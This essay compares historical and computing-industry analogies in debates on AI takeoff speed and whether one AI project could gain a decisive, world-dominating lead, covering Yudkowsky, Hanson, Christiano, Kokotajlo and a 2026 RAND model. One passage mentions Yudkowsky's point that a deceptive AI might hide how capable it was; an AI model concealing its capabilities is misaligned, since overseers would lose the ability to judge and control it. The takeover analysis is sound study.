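Yudkowsky imagined a small team that discovers a few deep insights, combines them with published research, and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. His main evidence was human evolution. People and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and have almost the same brain areas, yet chimpanzees do no science. He concluded that a fairly small change in design had made an enormous difference. He guessed that researchers still needed about ten major insights to build such an AI, and probably fewer than a hundred. He compared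 this kind of threshold to dialling a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't get you 90% of the result.

Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small gains, like those that made locomotives faster and more efficient. He compared a mind to New York City, which is a good city because of thousands of separate things. If someone built a new city in the desert with a better street plan, few people would move there. In his view, humans overtook chimpanzees because language let them pass on what they learned, and other species had no way to copy them.

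He also thought that first movers had gained less with each revolution because copying had become easier. When farming spread, about half the change came from farmers taking new land and half from their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh was an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, but it needed the rest of northern Europe as suppliers and customers. Software companies that move to Silicon Valley accept that departing employees will take some secrets with them, because the companies learn their competitors' secrets the same way. Yudkowsky answered that an organisation can keep its secrets if it is willing to pay for secrecy, citing the National Security Agency.

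Yudkowsky and Hanson came closest to discussing the computing cases when Yudkowsky said that, in the history of technology, one team had often got far ahead of another. Hanson agreed, but said that such leads were in relatively narrow things. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was a narrow thing too, a machine with a particular design, like a car. Hanson thought "intelligence" was just a name for being good at a vast range of tasks.

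The computing firms fit Hanson's description of narrow leads. Microsoft dominated PCs but failed in phones, and Google dominated search but could not build a lasting social network. Yudkowsky could reply, however, that Windows and search engines could not design their own successors.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed how much a small lead is worth. Carl Shulman, another participant in their earlier debate, had calculated that whoever could run digital copies of human brains 10% faster would soon control the whole market for them. Hanson thought that even being twice as good at one thing was often not a big advantage. Yudkowsky mentioned a study that found fivefold differences in productivity between factories, where the worst ones took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a 10% lead would probably not win a real market, though only because real markets are inefficient.

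Neither man considered that a 10% lead can be worth much more in a market with strong network effects. Hanson pointed out that a programming language with many users improves faster because more people work on it. He used this as an argument against the small team in a basement, but the same advantage can help a company like Microsoft that already has most of the users.

Hanson accepted copied brains as one exception to his argument. A copy that is almost right doesn't work at all, while one that is exactly right works as well as a person. If computing were already cheap when a team first succeeded, the team could quickly make many copies and gain a great deal of power. Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive at that point.

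The audience favoured the motion by 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the result is weak evidence of how many changed their minds. A few days later, Hanson remarked in his post *Debating Yudkowsky* that contrarians usually win such debates.

That post reduced the dispute to how large, or "chunky", the undiscovered insights into thinking are. One of Hanson's reasons for expecting small ones was Eurisko, a program that could modify itself but soon stopped improving. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, concluded that it needed more knowledge, and then built Cyc, a huge store of knowledge. Yudkowsky had pointed out in the debate that Cyc had not taken off either, after many years of work.

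Later progress in AI partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, learned from a huge amount of text, which supports Hanson's view that knowledge matters. It also used one general method for many tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Copying brains, the path Hanson thought most likely, has advanced much more slowly than machine learning.

### Do Google and Facebook already prove the point?

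When the recording appeared online, one listener thought the motion was obviously true, because Google and Facebook already controlled a much larger part of the world than early farmers or industrialists had. The two companies certainly reach more people than any early factory owner did, but that is different from controlling the world's resources. Google's and Meta's advertising revenue in 2025 was about 0.5% of a $100 trillion world economy, the figure Sytsma uses. Northern Europe gained far more from the Industrial Revolution, and Hanson granted in the debate that Northern Europe had come closer to taking over the world.

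The comparison also depends on whether the first mover is a company or a region, which the motion did not specify. A single company today may control more than a single mill owner did, but the leading region controls less than the leading region did then.

Another listener made the more limited point that Google, Apple and Facebook gradually build up advantages because they keep trade secrets and don't give all of them back to the wider community. Kokotajlo proposed a similar model eight years later.

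### Hanson's reply to Bostrom

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom again imagined a single project pulling ahead of the world, perhaps within days or months. Hanson reviewed the book that year and asked how a project with a tiny share of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else combined. Better software might speed up software development, but it would do so outside the project too. A project that hid its work would stop others from copying it but would also give up the income from selling it.

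Hanson compared Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the town square, commanding everyone to bow. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson thought that a mind good at many tasks would likewise need thousands of good parts, far more than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could invent.

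One reader answered that a new idea mattered more than new parts in three cases: handwashing by doctors, the shipping container and the Internet. The Internet did reuse existing computers and telephone lines, but it took over twenty years to get from ARPANET to the general public, and no single project owned the result. It shows that a new way of organising old parts can change the world, but Bostrom's scenario requires much more than that.

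### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano took up the argument for gradual change and debated it online with Yudkowsky in late 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the exchange. Christiano predicted that world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one year. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. People would therefore see extraordinary growth before the most extreme changes came. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

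Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual change was that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. The computing cases fit this argument, since AltaVista came before Google, MySpace before Facebook and CP/M before MS-DOS. But the later products still took most of their markets. Christiano's prediction is about how fast the world changes, and one company could still end up with most of the profits from a gradual change.

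Yudkowsky replied that steady progress on a graph can still bring a sudden change in what people can do. Suppose an AI scores 8 on some scale of ability and triples its score every year, to 24, 72 and 216. If it needs a score of 100 to do a scientist's work, it will be of little use in research for the first two years and then pass the threshold by a wide margin in the third. He added that regulation could keep useful early versions off the market, and that a deceptive AI might hide how capable it was.

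Yudkowsky's examples were inventions that either work or don't, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb. He also argued that no earlier cryptocurrency had both used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano preferred chess programs, ships and computers, which mostly improved along smooth curves. AI Impacts' data partly support both choices. The bomb was one of the ten largest jumps it found, and chess programs had no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. But the *Great Eastern* was a large jump in ship size, which counts against Christiano's choice of ships.

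Christiano admitted that human evolution is an awkward example for his view. He answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could still bring a large gain. The post compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department, so sales rise overnight when it finally does. AI companies are already trying hard to make their products useful, so Christiano expects them to have found most such easy gains. Yudkowsky replied that humans were never selected for building nuclear plants either. They were selected for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains were general enough for physics.

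Recent progress doesn't easily settle their disagreement, because both men expect existing trends to continue for a while. They differ mostly about what happens later, when AI becomes able to do the most important work.

### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded innovations

Even if progress is gradual, one project might get far enough ahead to dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave this at least a 30% chance in a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

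He first argued that at several points in the past few centuries, a leading country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of about four months to three years would be as great an advantage as a thirty-year lead was then.

Kokotajlo then used a model to explain how a project could get such a lead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project can either publish an innovation or keep it private, and it can use all the public innovations plus its own private ones.

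Suppose there are ten projects. The leader makes 12 innovations a year and the second makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. The other eight make 10 each and publish them all.

| After | Public innovations | Leader can use | Second can use | Each of the others can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 | 92 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 years | 160 | 184 | 180 | 160 |
| 3 years | 240 | 276 | 270 | 240 |

The other nine projects together make 90 innovations a year, more than seven times as many as the leader. The leader still has the most innovations to work with, and its lead over the second project grows from two to six. Kokotajlo added that projects with more innovations should also innovate faster, which would widen the gap further.

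But a lead of six innovations is very short. The second project gains 90 a year, so it will reach 276 about 24 days later. The projects that publish gain 80 a year and will get there in about five and a half months. If everyone then starts innovating ten times as fast, the second project will make up the six innovations in two or three days. Secrecy can create a lead, but the model does not show that the lead will last three years, or even four months.

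Kokotajlo thought research would speed up more than leaks and spying would. Soviet spies were inside the American atomic bomb project, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he expected AI projects to leak less than a whole economy. He also thought investors would support an unprofitable AI company for years, as Google's parent company had supported the AI laboratory DeepMind.

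In his example, the leading project starts a year ahead and its lead shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. At the slower end of his range, the lead would be well short of the thirty years he thought the project needed.

Christiano objected that a company that sells its technology can spend the money on more research, so one that hides everything should fall behind. Kokotajlo came to partly agree, because in a fast-growing economy last year's rich investors would be relatively poor this year, and a secretive project that depended on them would lose its lead. He suggested that a government might still keep a secret project ahead by taxing the whole economy to fund it. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of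 the others in this way.

Another participant pointed out that a company can sell a technology while keeping its workings secret. The example was Google, which lets people use its search engine without showing them how the ranking works. None of the other arguments used one of the four cases so directly. The example fits the model well, because Google built on public ideas such as citation analysis and anchor text and then added thousands of its own improvements.

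Kokotajlo later said his original argument contained a big mistake. The model is still a useful answer to the claim that a leader must innovate faster than everyone else combined, but it should not count as evidence for his 30% estimate.

### Which examples did they use?

The table covers the debates and posts described above and not everything these people have written.

| Writer | Main comparisons | Use of the four computing cases |
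|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Farming, industry, cities, Engelbart's tools | None as an example of a sudden lead |
| Yudkowsky | Human evolution, the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin | Windows Vista as a complex program, and the Internet as a source of information for an AI |
| Christiano | Farming, industry, chess programs, ships, world output | None as an example of a sudden lead |
| Kokotajlo | Warships, aircraft, colonial empires, the atomic bomb project | None in his post |

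Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's programs for playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. Whether history suggests that AI will bring a sudden advantage depends largely on the examples chosen, because farming and industry spread slowly while the atomic bomb changed war suddenly.

The four computing cases are a better guide to how a company keeps its customers than the comparisons with chimpanzees and warships, which involve no rival products or default settings. The computing cases are less useful for understanding machines that might do their own research.

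### RAND's model of a growing lead

Sytsma took a different approach in a February 2026 RAND report. He noted that earlier national leads, such as Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, had worn away, and asked what would have to be true for a lead in AI to grow instead.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is (the technology gap), how widely they use it (the deployment gap), and how many computers they have to run it on (the hardware gap). Some forces, such as imitation, shrink these gaps. Others widen them. Better AI is worth using more widely, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

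When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have run out, Sytsma describes the first two gaps like this:

yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + e × deployment gap

A negative a means the technology gap would shrink if nothing else affected it, and a negative e means the same for the deployment gap. The numbers b and c measure how strongly each gap widens the other. When a and e are both negative, the gaps still grow if b × c is greater than a × e.

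Suppose a is −0.14, so that the technology gap would halve in about five years by itself, and e is −0.20. Then a × e is 0.028. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.028, and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is more than 0.028, and even a tiny initial lead keeps growing. Sytsma calls this a "development flywheel", and it doesn't require AI to improve itself.

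The lead can also grow in two other ways. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, *a* becomes positive and the technology gap becomes self-reinforcing. Or the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres faster than the follower can, which he calls a "hardware moat". The second is a little like Google's use of search profits to pay for default status, since in both cases the company uses money from earlier success to buy an advantage that rivals cannot afford.

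Because nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, Sytsma ran it with 4,000 combinations of them. He counted a lead as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40% and 60% of the simulations produced a decisive lead, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. In 96% of these cases, AI was speeding up its own progress. Only 82 of the 4,000 simulations produced a decisive lead without that, nearly all of them through the hardware moat.

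These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not odds for the real world. He let the parameter *a* vary from −0.30 to 0.50. With plentiful hardware, any positive value makes the gap grow, however weak the other links are. If the simulations drew evenly from that range, five-eighths of them assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start. The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess, since it assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the leader's gain never spreads to the follower.

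The model also assumes that AI works reliably and can completely replace human workers. It leaves out allies, other countries and military power. Sytsma describes his results as showing how the system behaves, not as a calibrated forecast. They are mainly useful for showing that a lead can grow for different reasons, and that a follower needs to know which reason applies.

### When capabilities are close

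In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls. Many people took this as a sign that no AI developer could stay ahead for long. Sytsma thinks R1 showed that rivals can close the gap in capability, at least for a time. But a developer that makes a good model more cheaply does not thereby gain the leader's customers or data centres.

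Suppose five AI developers take turns having the best model, each for three months, but one of them has 70% of the customers because its assistant comes preinstalled on most phones. A ranking of the models would show a close race, yet one company would dominate the market, much as in web search. If customers could easily use several assistants at once, the same race might instead produce five companies of similar size. How often the lead changes shows how hard the technology is to match, but it is weak evidence of which kind of market will follow.

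In several of the computing cases, market share didn't match quality. Google's share of searches kept growing even when testers found no significant difference between its results and Yahoo's, and few people chose Bing until someone paid them to try it. A rival AI could likewise catch up in quality but gain few users if most people never tried it.

An AI company's lead of a few months in capability may matter less than how it uses that time. It could sign contracts with phone makers, persuade businesses to build their work around its product, or attract outside developers. Microsoft did most of this with MS-DOS, which was never far ahead of its rivals.

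### When AI does the research

A short lead could be worth much more if AI did most of the work of improving AI. With a six-month lead, the leader is about 40% more capable than the follower if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

The follower's delay may change, though. Its own AI would be speeding up too, and it could copy whatever leaked or was published. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. On that view, many projects would speed up before any of them had the great kind. Yudkowsky expects the first AI that really works to have a large advantage at once, because it could test changes to its own thinking and use far more computing power than any human brain.

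The four computing cases can't show which of them is right, because people did the research in every case. Google's engineers, for example, constantly improved a search engine that never started improving itself.

The difference would also matter to anyone trying to stop a leader from becoming dominant. In one test, Sytsma had the follower slow the leader's research and restrict its ability to expand. When the leader's growth came mainly from investment in hardware, this prevented a decisive lead in over 90% of cases, even if the leader's income was five times the follower's. When AI was speeding up its own progress, it did so in only 12% of cases. Earlier action worked better than later action, even when it was weaker.

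It would therefore help to keep measuring how many months ahead the leader is as research speeds up. If progress becomes ten times as fast and a ten-month lead shrinks to one month, the leader is no further ahead in capability than before. If the lead stays at ten months, it equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace.
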